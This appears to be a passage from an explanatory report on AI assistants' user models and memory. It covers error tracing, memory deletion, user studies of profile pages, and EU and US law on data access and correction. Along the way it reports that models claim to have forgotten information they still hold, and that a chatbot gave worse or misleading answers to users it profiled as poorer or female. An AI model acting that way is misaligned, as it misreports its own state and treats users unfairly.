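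Extra copies make the cause harder to find. If six items all implied that the host was vegan, a random combination would remove all six only once in 64 tries on average. A sample of 32 combinations would have about a 60% chance of never removing all six, and the vegan menus might then seem to have no cause in the context. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also finds that scoring methods break down when a context contains repetition. An assistant that keeps chats, notes, a summary and its own earlier suggestions could plausibly hold six copies.

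The result also depends on which words the engineer traces. If the assistant writes "Since you're vegan, here are three ideas" and then lists the meals, the meals follow from that opening. Tracing only the list might turn up no source, so the engineer should trace the opening words.

Tracing an error is harder for people outside the company, because many commercial models don't provide the probabilities that ContextCite needs. Outsiders can instead repeat a request many times and count the answers, as in the invented example, but only if they can control what is in the context.

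### The smallest set that changes the result

Another approach is to search directly for a group of items whose removal changes the outcome. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) does this for recommendations by finding the smallest set of a person's own actions, such as ratings and reviews, without which the system would have recommended something else. In one example, a shopper sees a baby stroller because they gave a high rating to a storage unit for baby things. Without that rating, the top recommendation would have been a television streaming device.

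PRINCE works on recommenders that treat people, products, reviews and categories as points in a network. The system simulates a random walk that starts from the shopper, follows links and keeps jumping back to the start. It recommends the product that the walk visits most often, leaving out those the shopper has already dealt with. To compare the recommended product with a possible replacement, PRINCE gives each action a a contribution:

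cₐ = wₐ × (score of recommended product from a − score of replacement from a)

Here wₐ is the chance that the walk follows the link created by that action. The two scores measure how often a walk starting from the item at the other end of the link would visit each product. The recommended product stays ahead as long as the contributions of the remaining actions add up to more than zero.

In the paper's small example, two actions contribute 0.095 and −0.022, for a total of 0.073. Removing the larger contribution leaves −0.022, so the replacement is recommended instead and the explanation consists of that one action. With more actions, PRINCE removes them one by one, starting with the largest contribution, until the total is no longer positive. It repeats this for each possible replacement and keeps the smallest set. PRINCE calculates the scores on a network without any of the shopper's actions,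 so removing actions doesn't change the scores. It can therefore guarantee the smallest set without trying every combination.

For 500 users from each site, the sets averaged 3.4 actions on Amazon and 1.7 on the book site Goodreads when the replacement had to come from the system's top five products. Removing the actions that contributed most to the recommended product, without considering the replacement, took an average of 4.6 actions on Amazon and 2.2 on Goodreads. The sets were smaller when the designer allowed more candidate replacements, because it was easier to find one that could overtake the recommended product. On Amazon, their size fell from 5.1 actions with three candidates to 1.8 with twenty.

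For the host, the smallest set is the note and the chat together. PRINCE's shortcut wouldn't find it, because the effects of text on a language model don't simply add up. Engineers could instead remove everything related to food, confirm that the vegan menus stop, and then put items back one at a time. Any item that brings the menus back by itself is a cause, although this test would miss items that bring them back only in combination.

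The smallest set may include accurate ratings. The shopper may like the storage unit, and deleting that rating to remove one stroller recommendation could make other recommendations worse.

### What a correct repair deletes

In the invented example, deleting the note and the chat brings vegan menus down to 5%. That fixes the weeknight meals, but it also removes the record of the friend's diet, which the host may want the assistant to have for the next dinner party.

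A more careful repair deletes the note and any entries based on it, such as "Prefers plant-based protein". It keeps the chat and attaches a correction, "The friend is vegan; the user eats meat", which the system retrieves whenever it retrieves the chat. It also stops the memory process from reading the old message and writing the false note again.

This kind of deletion needs the provenance links. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a memory in which each summary or reflection is linked to the items it came from, so that a deletion can spread to whatever depends on the deleted item. A list of deleted items prevents the system from retrieving them later. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows that deleting only the messages that match a request is not enough, because later messages depend on earlier ones and carry the information forward. If the host once replied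 "the lentils were good, what else is like that?", that message doesn't mention veganism but could still steer the assistant towards it.

Asking the assistant to forget is unreliable. Ohrimenko found that current models fail to delete information even when they reply that they have forgotten it. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a request to forget changed nothing in most memory systems. The simplest system has no way to delete anything and stores the request like any other message, so "forget that I'm vegan" would add another mention of being vegan. When Mem0 failed, its answers usually repeated the information the user had asked it to forget.

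The host's engineers should therefore test the repair by running two requests many times each. An ordinary weeknight request should produce vegan menus about 5% of the time, and a request for a dinner with the same friend should still produce them nearly every time. If the second rate drops, the repair has deleted too much.

### Errors that come from training

The remaining 5% may not be an error, since some ordinary weeknight dinners happen to be vegan. To check whether the host's data contributes to it, the engineers can send the same request from a blank account. If that also gives 5%, the host's data doesn't explain it. If a blank account gave 90%, the cause would be the model or its general instructions, and the host couldn't fix it by deleting data.

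Removal tests can't identify such errors on their own. Suppose a nurse tells a chatbot that she is a woman, but the model would have assumed so anyway because she is a nurse. Removing her message changes nothing, so the message gets a score near zero, even though it is true and relevant.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this problem on three open models. They trained each model on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave it questions with six passages, three from those documents and three from documents it had not seen. They checked whether scores from ContextCite and three similar methods could distinguish the two kinds of passage. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that the model would have given the same answer without it.

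Influence estimates look for causes in the training data. The ideal test would retrain the model without one training example and see how its response changed, but repeating that for every example would be far too expensive. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the finished model:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the response to explain. L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L lists how L changes with a small change in each model parameter. H describes how the average training error curves around the current parameters, and its inverse adjusts for that curvature. The simplest version leaves H out, multiplies the lists for z and q entry by entry and adds up the results. For a model with two parameters, the lists (2, 1) and (1, 1) give 3, so learning the example also makes the response more likely. If the second list is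 (−1, 1) instead, the result is −1, so learning the example makes the response slightly less likely.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any small change to the model would increase its average error, but large models are rarely trained that far. It also has the same weakness as removing one note at a time. If thousands of web pages describe nurses as women, together they produce the assumption that a nurse is a woman, but leaving out any one of them would change almost nothing.

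In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates find the right examples. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the cases that only the model trained with them had learned. The estimates should then have picked out those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the figure was at most 35%, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Many of the other sentences were related to the fact but didn't state it, such as ones mentioning Paris but not France.

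These models were far smaller than current chatbots, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, if the method does poorly at finding sentences about the capital of France, a developer should treat its results for an assumption about nurses or vegans as leads to investigate. Even after finding the right pages, the developer would need to train the finished model further to correct it. For one user, it is easier to state the correct fact in the context or use steering to counteract the assumption, and then repeat the request to see whether the answer changes.

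## What people do when they are shown their profile

An engineer can trace the lentils back to a misread message only after somebody, usually the host, notices that the assistant is wrong about the host. A profile page helps only if people open it, find the errors and correct them in a way the system can use.

### How many people look

The evidence on how many users open such pages is thin and indirect. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memories of its users and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user. That is close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues found, and it suggests that few people manage what ChatGPT remembers about them while chatting. But it doesn't measure visits to the memory page, which people might read even if they never tell ChatGPT to remember anything.

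Some users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) didn't know that tools for managing memories existed, which suggests one reason why visits could be rare. One person imagined switching memory off with something like a browser's incognito window, which ChatGPT offers as a temporary chat.

Most of what researchers know about how people respond to their profiles comes from studies of recruited participants, who may look more closely than someone passing through a settings menu. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many users open their profile page and how many change anything on it.

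### What TalkTuner's users noticed

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to try the TalkTuner dashboard. Each person asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, one with a dashboard that only displayed the chatbot's estimates of them, and one with a dashboard that had controls. All of them had used chatbots before, and 16 were students or researchers.

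The profiles contained plenty of errors for people to find. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education matched what people had reported about themselves 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, the figure was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

The study doesn't report what share of these errors people caught, but a mistake about one's own gender is hard to miss. One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses and saw on the dashboard that it had classified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues observed several cases like this, in which the estimate was wrong about the person but explained how the chatbot was treating them.

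Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers, by changing an attribute and asking again. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he lowered the socioeconomic status in his profile. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers with her gender set to male and said this made her sad.

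People could not have found these differences by reading even an accurate profile, because a single answer doesn't show what someone else would have received. In the researchers' own tests, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When they set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights, which a poorer user would have had no reason to doubt.

Seven participants worried about privacy, and some of them mentioned targeted advertising. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. One pointed out that a person with a low income might not enjoy having to correct the profile by setting their income to "low". Most participants still wanted the dashboard. On average, participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 and their wish for the controls at 6.00.

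### Whether explanations help people make corrections

Someone who has found an error still needs to know which change will fix it. TalkTuner gave users one control for each attribute, but most systems are less direct. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether it helps to explain how a system reasons.

Researchers built an internet radio service called AuPair and had 62 people use it at home over five days. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then correct it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with a song (too mellow, for example) or adding a rule, such as a strong preference for garage rock.

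Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen group of 30 also spent 15 minutes learning how AuPair picked songs, including how it judged which artists are similar from the words people write about them. Someone who knows this can work out that a specific word such as "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than a common one such as "oldies".

The group that received the extra lesson scored higher on questions about which action would produce a given result, both straight afterwards and five days later. The other group's scores didn't improve significantly with use, but its confidence in its understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the 5.3 reported by the group that had the lesson.

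It is less clear that the explanation led to better radio stations, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the music. In both groups, people whose understanding *improved* more over the five days tended to be more satisfied, although this link fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). They were also more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort. That link was significant but weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation in people's answers.

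Kulesza and colleagues took this as a sign that better understanding leads to better corrections. But the researchers could not assign people to improve their understanding, and people who liked their stations may also have explored them more and learned from it. In the group with the extra lesson, people whose understanding improved more also made more adjustments. The other group showed no such pattern, which gives some support to the researchers' interpretation.

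Kulesza and colleagues also asked whether the extra detail put people off, and it doesn't seem to have. Both groups found the work about equally demanding. Of the 30 people who had the full explanation, 22 ended the study more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the other 32. The researchers called the result for the first group significant because 22 of 30 is significantly more than half, but comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the advantage is likely but not certain.

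### Counting the same evidence twice

A correction can make a user model worse even when the person is trying to help. Suppose a tutoring program estimates from a pupil's answers that there is an 80% chance she can subtract fractions. It shows her this estimate and asks for her own. She isn't sure, so she trusts the program and says 80%.

If the program treats the pupil's reply as new evidence, its confidence will rise from 80% to 94%. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and combining two independent pieces of evidence means multiplying their odds, which gives 16 to 1. But the reply adds no new information, because the program has counted the pupil's test answers twice, once directly and once through her opinion of them.

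Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, propose a statistical repair. They assume that a person combines what the system shows with what they already know, following the ordinary rules of probability. The system can then work backwards to find what the person added:

weight of the person's own knowledge = odds they gave / odds they were shown

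It multiplies its odds by this weight rather than by the odds the person gave. If the pupil repeats 80%, or 4 to 1, the weight is 4/4 = 1 and the estimate doesn't change. If she says 90%, or 9 to 1, the weight is 9/4 = 2.25.

| The pupil sees 80% and answers | Estimate if her answer counts as new evidence | Estimate with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |
| 60% | **86%** | 60% |

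In the last row, the pupil thinks the program has overrated her and lowers the figure to 60%. The repair makes the program's estimate end at her figure, when it would otherwise go *up*. In a model with many connected estimates, the repair also determines how far her answer about one skill should change the estimates for other skills.

The researchers tested the method on predicting star ratings from the words in Amazon reviews of kitchen products, a task whose right answers they knew. They recruited 48 students and researchers and kept the results of 45. Each person used sliders to show how relevant each of 70 keywords was to a product's rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the program's estimates, learned from 500 reviews, for the other 22.

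The researchers then measured the program's error on 4,649 other reviews, as the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars:

| What the program used | Error |
|---|---|
| Reviews only | 1.835 |
| Reviews and answers from people who saw no estimates | 1.749 |
| Reviews and answers from people who saw the estimates | 1.744 |
| The same answers, with the repair | 1.705 |

People's answers improved the program's predictions even without the repair for double counting. The error fell by 0.091 without the repair and by 0.130 with it, so double counting reduced the possible improvement by about 30%. The repair improved the predictions for all 22 people who had seen the estimates.

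These people were judging keywords, whereas someone reviewing a profile is judging claims about themselves. The host knows for certain that they eat meat, so an estimate on the screen won't sway them, and the system should replace it with their statement. Double counting is a greater risk when people are unsure of the answer, as they often are about their skills or whether they would like something they haven't tried.

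The repair also relies on people reasoning more carefully than they may in practice. Daee and colleagues warn that a displayed number can act as an anchor, pulling answers towards it. A user who leaves "80%" alone may mean "I know this is right" or "I have no reason to disagree", and the repair would treat both as adding nothing. A click on a plain "Correct" button on a profile page is ambiguous in the same way. Any such repair requires the system to record what was on the screen when the person answered.

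### Descriptions that fit everyone

People are often unsure about descriptions of their own character, and a description can look personal when it is generic. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave a questionnaire about interests to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from an astrology book Forer had found at a newsstand.

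The students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics. The average was about 4.3, and only five students gave it less than 4. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 of the 13:

| Statement | Students who marked it true |
|---|---|
| Tends to be self-critical | 38 of 39 |
| Sometimes has serious doubts about past decisions | 38 of 39 |
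| Has security as a major goal in life | 28 of 39 |
| Has some rather unrealistic aspirations | 12 of 39 |

People accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves in particular. Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum.

Forer's students judged the individual statements in the sketch more critically than the sketch as a whole. Sixteen of them gave the sketch a perfect 5, but only two marked every statement as true. At least 14 therefore gave the top rating to a description containing something they had not accepted. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgments of single statements, which is another reason to check a profile claim by claim.

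Checking each claim doesn't solve the whole problem, because 38 of the 39 students were probably right to call themselves self-critical. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research that followed Forer and objected to the idea that gullibility leads people to accept such statements. Many of the statements are true of nearly everybody. In a user model, "is sometimes self-critical" doesn't help the system distinguish this user from anyone else, but a person asked only whether it is accurate has no reason to reject it.

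People are therefore likely to catch wrong facts more reliably than vague traits. The host can reject "is vegan" immediately, but would find it harder to reject "values a thoughtful relationship with food". That trait could have come from the same misread message and could lead the assistant to suggest the same lentils.

Older research gives this some support. Dickson and Kelly report that people often have no trouble telling true from false feedback when it is specific. They also describe a 1979 study in which Greene, Harris and Macon showed students their real test results alongside a reversed version and asked which were theirs. Second-year students were better at recognising their intellectual strengths and weaknesses than their personal characteristics. In the first of the study's two experiments, which had only 17 participants, they could not reliably tell their own personality profile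 from the reversed one.

People also accept a description more readily when it is flattering or when they are told it is specifically for them. Every AI-written profile is in effect presented that way. A description can also change how people see themselves. In one study in the review, people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance, and those described as dominant later rated themselves as more dominant. If a chatbot told a user that they were assertive and then asked them about it, their answer might partly repeat the chatbot's description, much as the pupil repeated the tutor's 80%.

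### Tests with AI-written profiles

Researchers have found a similar effect with AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), 238 people read fictitious predictions about their behaviour. They rated the predictions as highly believable when told that an AI system had made them, although they had seen no evidence that the system worked. People who believed these predictions also tended to believe ones attributed to astrology or a personality test. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people found false predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful when they were favourable.

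These results show that people will accept an invented description, but not that real AI-written profiles contain nothing individual. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) used a better test, in which listeners rated random profiles and profiles that language models had written from the listener's own history. Listeners rated their own profiles higher, so the profiles contained something individual. Ratings also depended on which model had written the text, with Llama models rated highest, so part of a high rating may reflect the writing.

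None of these three studies compares specific facts with vague traits in the same profile, so the idea that people are better at catching wrong facts than wrong traits still rests mainly on the older psychology research. A simple, direct test would be to plant false facts and false traits in people's real profiles and count how many of each those people find.

Companies' own accuracy figures would also be easier to interpret if users rated a stranger's profile as well as their own. Users judged about 88.5% of the interests on Meta's profile pages accurate. If they said that 80% of a stranger's interests applied to them too, most of that apparent accuracy would come from interests that many people share.

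Besides asking "Is this true?", a profile page could ask "Is this more true of you than of most people?" Harris and Greene found in 1984 that students rated a Barnum description as more accurate than their real test results but less individual, so people can make this distinction when asked. The added question might therefore help remove entries that users would otherwise accept as true.

### When a single event becomes a label

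People object to some descriptions of their character, especially when a system keeps acting on those descriptions. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, October 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, and bases its main findings on the eight who were asked specifically about memory.

One user said that her companion had wrongly inferred, from how often she confided in it, that she wanted a listener more than advice. Another complained that a companion treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. A third said that theirs still classed them as guarded even when they spoke openly. In each case the companion had turned a particular behaviour into a fixed trait.

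These users met the label "introverted" through the companion's behaviour, repeatedly and in situations where it didn't fit. This may be why they rejected it, even though the Barnum effect tends to make people accept such words. Someone who would agree with "You can be reserved" on a profile page may object when a companion treats them, for the third time, as someone who would prefer to stay at home. Using a system for a few weeks may therefore expose wrong traits that reading its profile page would not.

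The users wanted different kinds of control. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Another wanted an editable store where she could mark entries as wrong or out of date, and two more talked about inspecting, changing or deleting what the companion kept. These wishes are compatible, but a profile page only lets users view and edit memories. Some users also complained that systems failed to use things they had deliberately told them, so remembering less would not have satisfied everyone.

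Guo and colleagues turned the interviews into written instructions for companions. One instruction is to conclude no more from a memory than it supports, so that a companion doesn't judge someone's personality by one bad night. They compared 400 pairs of answers from five models, where one answer in each pair was produced with the full instructions and the other without them. One AI judge preferred the answer with the instructions in 36.5% of pairs and the answer without them in 21.3%. For a second judge, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. The judges agreed on only 220 of the 400 pairs, and no companion users rated the answers, so it isn't yet clear that the instructions would satisfy the people who complained.

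### Whether people trust the system to the right degree

A profile display should raise trust in a system that deserves it and lower trust in one that doesn't. TalkTuner moved trust in both directions. Ten of its 19 users linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its profile of them, and finding stereotyped answers often made people trust it less. These reactions are sensible but an imperfect guide to whether a chatbot deserves trust, since one that correctly guesses someone's age could still give them a dangerous exercise plan.

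*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study at MIT, gives more reason for concern. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to it, they predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy and honesty, so they were judging a chatbot they had designed rather than a profile of themselves. The researchers compared these predictions with scores they calculated from the activations of the model, a small version of Llama.

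People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than its scores indicated, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user). Still, higher predictions tended to go with higher scores for every trait, so people had some idea of what they had made.

The 11 errors are weaker evidence than the count suggests, partly because many of the 15 traits were opposite ends of the same scale, such as "funny" and "serious", and so were not separate tests. The score for making things up was also only weakly related to how strongly a set of instructions called for it. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting people's predictions to the scale of the scores may have made them look more extreme than they were.

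After making their predictions, 42 of the participants saw the scores as a circular chart, and the other 38 did not. People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. But it made no significant difference to how often they revised their instructions, what kind of chatbot they ended up with, or how well they thought they could predict its unintended behaviour.

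At the end of the session, people who saw the chart rated their trust in their chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for those who did not see it. Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but their data support this only weakly. The group that saw the chart started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because people trusted the chatbot more without getting better at designing it.

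The chart could still help someone who read it critically. One participant had explicitly asked for truth and honesty but saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing either, and the chatbot then told the participant something false.

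## What the law lets people see and correct

Companies decide what their profile pages show, but people in the European Union can also demand to know what a company holds about them. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The people whose ChatGPT memories Dash and colleagues studied used this right to obtain their data.

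Three articles of the GDPR matter most for a user model:

| Article | What a person can ask for | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A copy of their data and any available information about where it came from | Whenever a company processes data about them |
| 15(1)(h) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and its likely consequences | At least when Article 22 covers the decision |
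| 16 | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | Whenever the data is wrong or incomplete for its purpose |
| 22 | Freedom from fully automated decisions or, where the law allows them, usually a human review and a chance to contest the result | When the decision has legal or similarly significant effects |

The rights to a copy and to correction apply to a note about someone's diet as much as to a bank's records. Article 22 is much narrower, and the GDPR's own examples of what it covers are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

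In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the copy a person receives after an access request must reproduce all their data faithfully and intelligibly. A memory summary that leaves out details, as OpenAI says ChatGPT's may, would therefore be an incomplete answer to such a request. The company must also check who is asking, since an impostor could otherwise obtain someone else's profile.

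### Correcting an opinion or a prediction

Inferred attributes almost certainly count as personal data. The main authority is the CJEU's 2017 Nowak judgment. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his marked script. The Court held that his answers were his personal data, and that the examiner's comments were too because they expressed an opinion about his performance and could affect him. By the same reasoning, the inference "is vegan" is the host's personal data even though the host never said it.

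In 2014, the CJEU held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, although the facts it contained about the applicant were. A company might counter that its system's reasoning about a user is like that analysis. This argument could work for general rules about how to interpret messages, but it is weaker for an entry such as "is vegan", which is a claim about a particular person.

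Correction is harder to get than access. Nowak's case fell under the 1995 directive, which contained a right to correction similar to the one in the GDPR that later replaced it. The Court said he could not use that right to change his wrong answers after the exam, because the script was meant to record what he knew that day, and wrong answers are an accurate record of that. He could have asked for a correction if the exam body had mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost some of his pages or misreported what the examiner thought.

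So whether data is accurate depends on what it is for. Suppose a chatbot's memory contains "Vegan, 80%" for a host who isn't vegan. The company could argue that the entry is accurate because the system did produce that estimate. But if the chatbot uses the entry to choose the host's dinner, the entry is meant to describe what the host eats, and it is wrong. The second argument seems closer to the CJEU's reasoning in Nowak, but the court has not applied it to a prediction of this kind.

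Predictions about the future are harder to dispute because nobody can prove today that a 30% chance of missing a loan payment next year is wrong. But the borrower can correct the data behind the estimate, such as an old address, and ask the company to recalculate it. Article 16 also lets people complete their data with a supplementary statement, so the host could have "eats meat; the friend is vegan" added to the record.

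### A refused phone contract

The fullest ruling on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated CK as not creditworthy.

Dun & Bradstreet supplied the assessment but did not itself refuse the contract. However, the CJEU had already ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this applies if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

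Dun & Bradstreet told CK a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. That score suggested very good credit, the opposite of the result the phone company had acted on. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had told CK enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling.

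CK went back to court, and the court asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value the formula gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated.

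An invented example shows why a formula can be a poor explanation. Suppose an agency requires 600 points and calculates them as

score = 300 + 4 × age + 60 × years at address + district points

A 30-year-old customer has lived at her address for one year, according to the agency's records, and her district is worth 40 points. Her score is 300 + 120 + 60 + 40 = 520, so she is refused. She could work this out herself, but a real formula might have hundreds of terms. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result:

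| Change to the customer's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | Refused |
| Two years at the address | 580 | Refused |
| A district worth 100 points | 580 | Refused |
| Both of these changes | 640 | Accepted |
| Three years at the address | **640** | **Accepted** |

If she has actually lived there for three years, she can see from the last row that she lost the contract because of a mistake in the records. She can then use Article 16 to correct it.

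But the agency could choose changes that hide this. If it reported only the second and third rows, she might conclude that neither her address history nor her district mattered. Removing one memory at a time can mislead engineers in a similar way. The Court did not say how many changes a company must report or who should choose them. It said that a national court could find the method sufficient, but did not make it a general requirement.

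Under the ruling, CK's right to a copy of her data lets her verify what went into the assessment. The same right covers the credit profile that the phone company received, if Dun & Bradstreet had shown her a different one. Her separate right to an explanation covers the difference between the two results. A company that keeps user models therefore can't meet its duty by explaining a profile that its system did not use.

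### When a company claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it did not have to tell CK more because doing so would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a business secret.

The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. In the invented example, the authority or court could read the whole formula and order the agency to tell the customer only which data it used and which changes would have got her accepted.

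This is a sensible compromise, since an authority can check an explanation against the real system without revealing the system to competitors. But it depends on the authority having enough time and expertise. The Luxembourg ruling came more than five years after CK's first court victory, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Few people would go that far over a €10 phone contract, and even fewer would do so over a wrong recipe.

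### Credit reports and inferences in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, but it has regulated credit reports since 1970. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can see their files and dispute the contents. The credit agency usually has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. If the dispute fails, the person can add a short statement to the file, much as the tutoring system Mr Collins recorded the student's assessment alongside the system's.

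A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, so the person knows which file to check for errors. The law doesn't let people replace a score simply because they think it's too low, but they can learn the main factors that lowered it.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tested how well this works in a study it reported to Congress in 2012. Participants went through their credit reports with a trained helper and disputed the errors they found. The researchers then compared the participants' credit scores before and after the disputes. A minority of participants found errors that could have affected their scores, and most of those who filed disputes got at least one change to their reports. Only a small share of all participants moved to a lower credit risk category.

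The study supports checking individual entries, because a correction can change the terms of a loan for a few people even if most reports contain no serious mistake. It probably overstates how well people would do on their own, since participants had help and a reason to look for errors. It also counts only errors that someone could recognise. Errors would be harder for a chatbot user to find, because people can compare the debts and payments on a credit report with their own records, while a chatbot's assumptions may not be written down anywhere.

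California goes further than federal law. Its consumer privacy act counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see inferences a company generated itself, although the company need not reveal trade secrets such as the algorithm behind them. Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask companies to correct inaccurate personal information.

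California's privacy agency finished rules on automated decisions in 2025 and gave companies already using such systems until January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. People can ask how the system worked and what conclusions it produced about them, and they can often opt out. As in Europe, the strongest rights apply to a short list of important decisions rather than to everyday personalisation.

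### Where European law stands in late 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, but they are not yet law. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, agreed on their position in October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February and can then begin negotiating with the Council.

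The European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have exempted some profiles stored under code numbers from access requests. EU governments rejected this, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a draft report from Parliament's committees also largely preserves the safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions.

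The right of access is more at risk. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that people make "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), focuses instead on whether the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive under the draft.

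The difference matters to people who want their data for a dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A company could say that such a request is really about pay or dismissal. Turki also describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

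The June draft would also clarify Article 22. A company may make a fully automated decision if this is necessary for a contract, and the draft would allow this even if a human could have made the same decision. Automated decisions would be easier to justify, but people would keep the right to contest them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so the right can apply even when a human makes the final choice.

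It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses Article 86 covers, such as employment and education, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, but a right concerning high-risk systems is hard to apply before the rules defining those systems take effect.

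### What this means for a chatbot's memory

A written memory entry is the easy case. It is personal data, so the host can ask for a copy, ask where it came from and demand a correction if it is wrong. What a correction can achieve depends on the kind of error:

| What went wrong | What the host could ask for |
|---|---|
| A guest typed "I'm vegan" on the host's phone | Correction, because the statement is not about the host |
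| The chatbot took the friend's diet for the host's | Correction of the entry, though the message behind it is accurate |
| The host was vegan until last year | An update, if the chatbot treats the entry as current |
| The chatbot applied a true note about one dinner to every meal | Nothing to correct; the host might object to how the chatbot uses the note |

Article 16 covers only inaccurate and incomplete data, but many problems with a chatbot's memory, including the last case, arise when the system uses accurate data badly.

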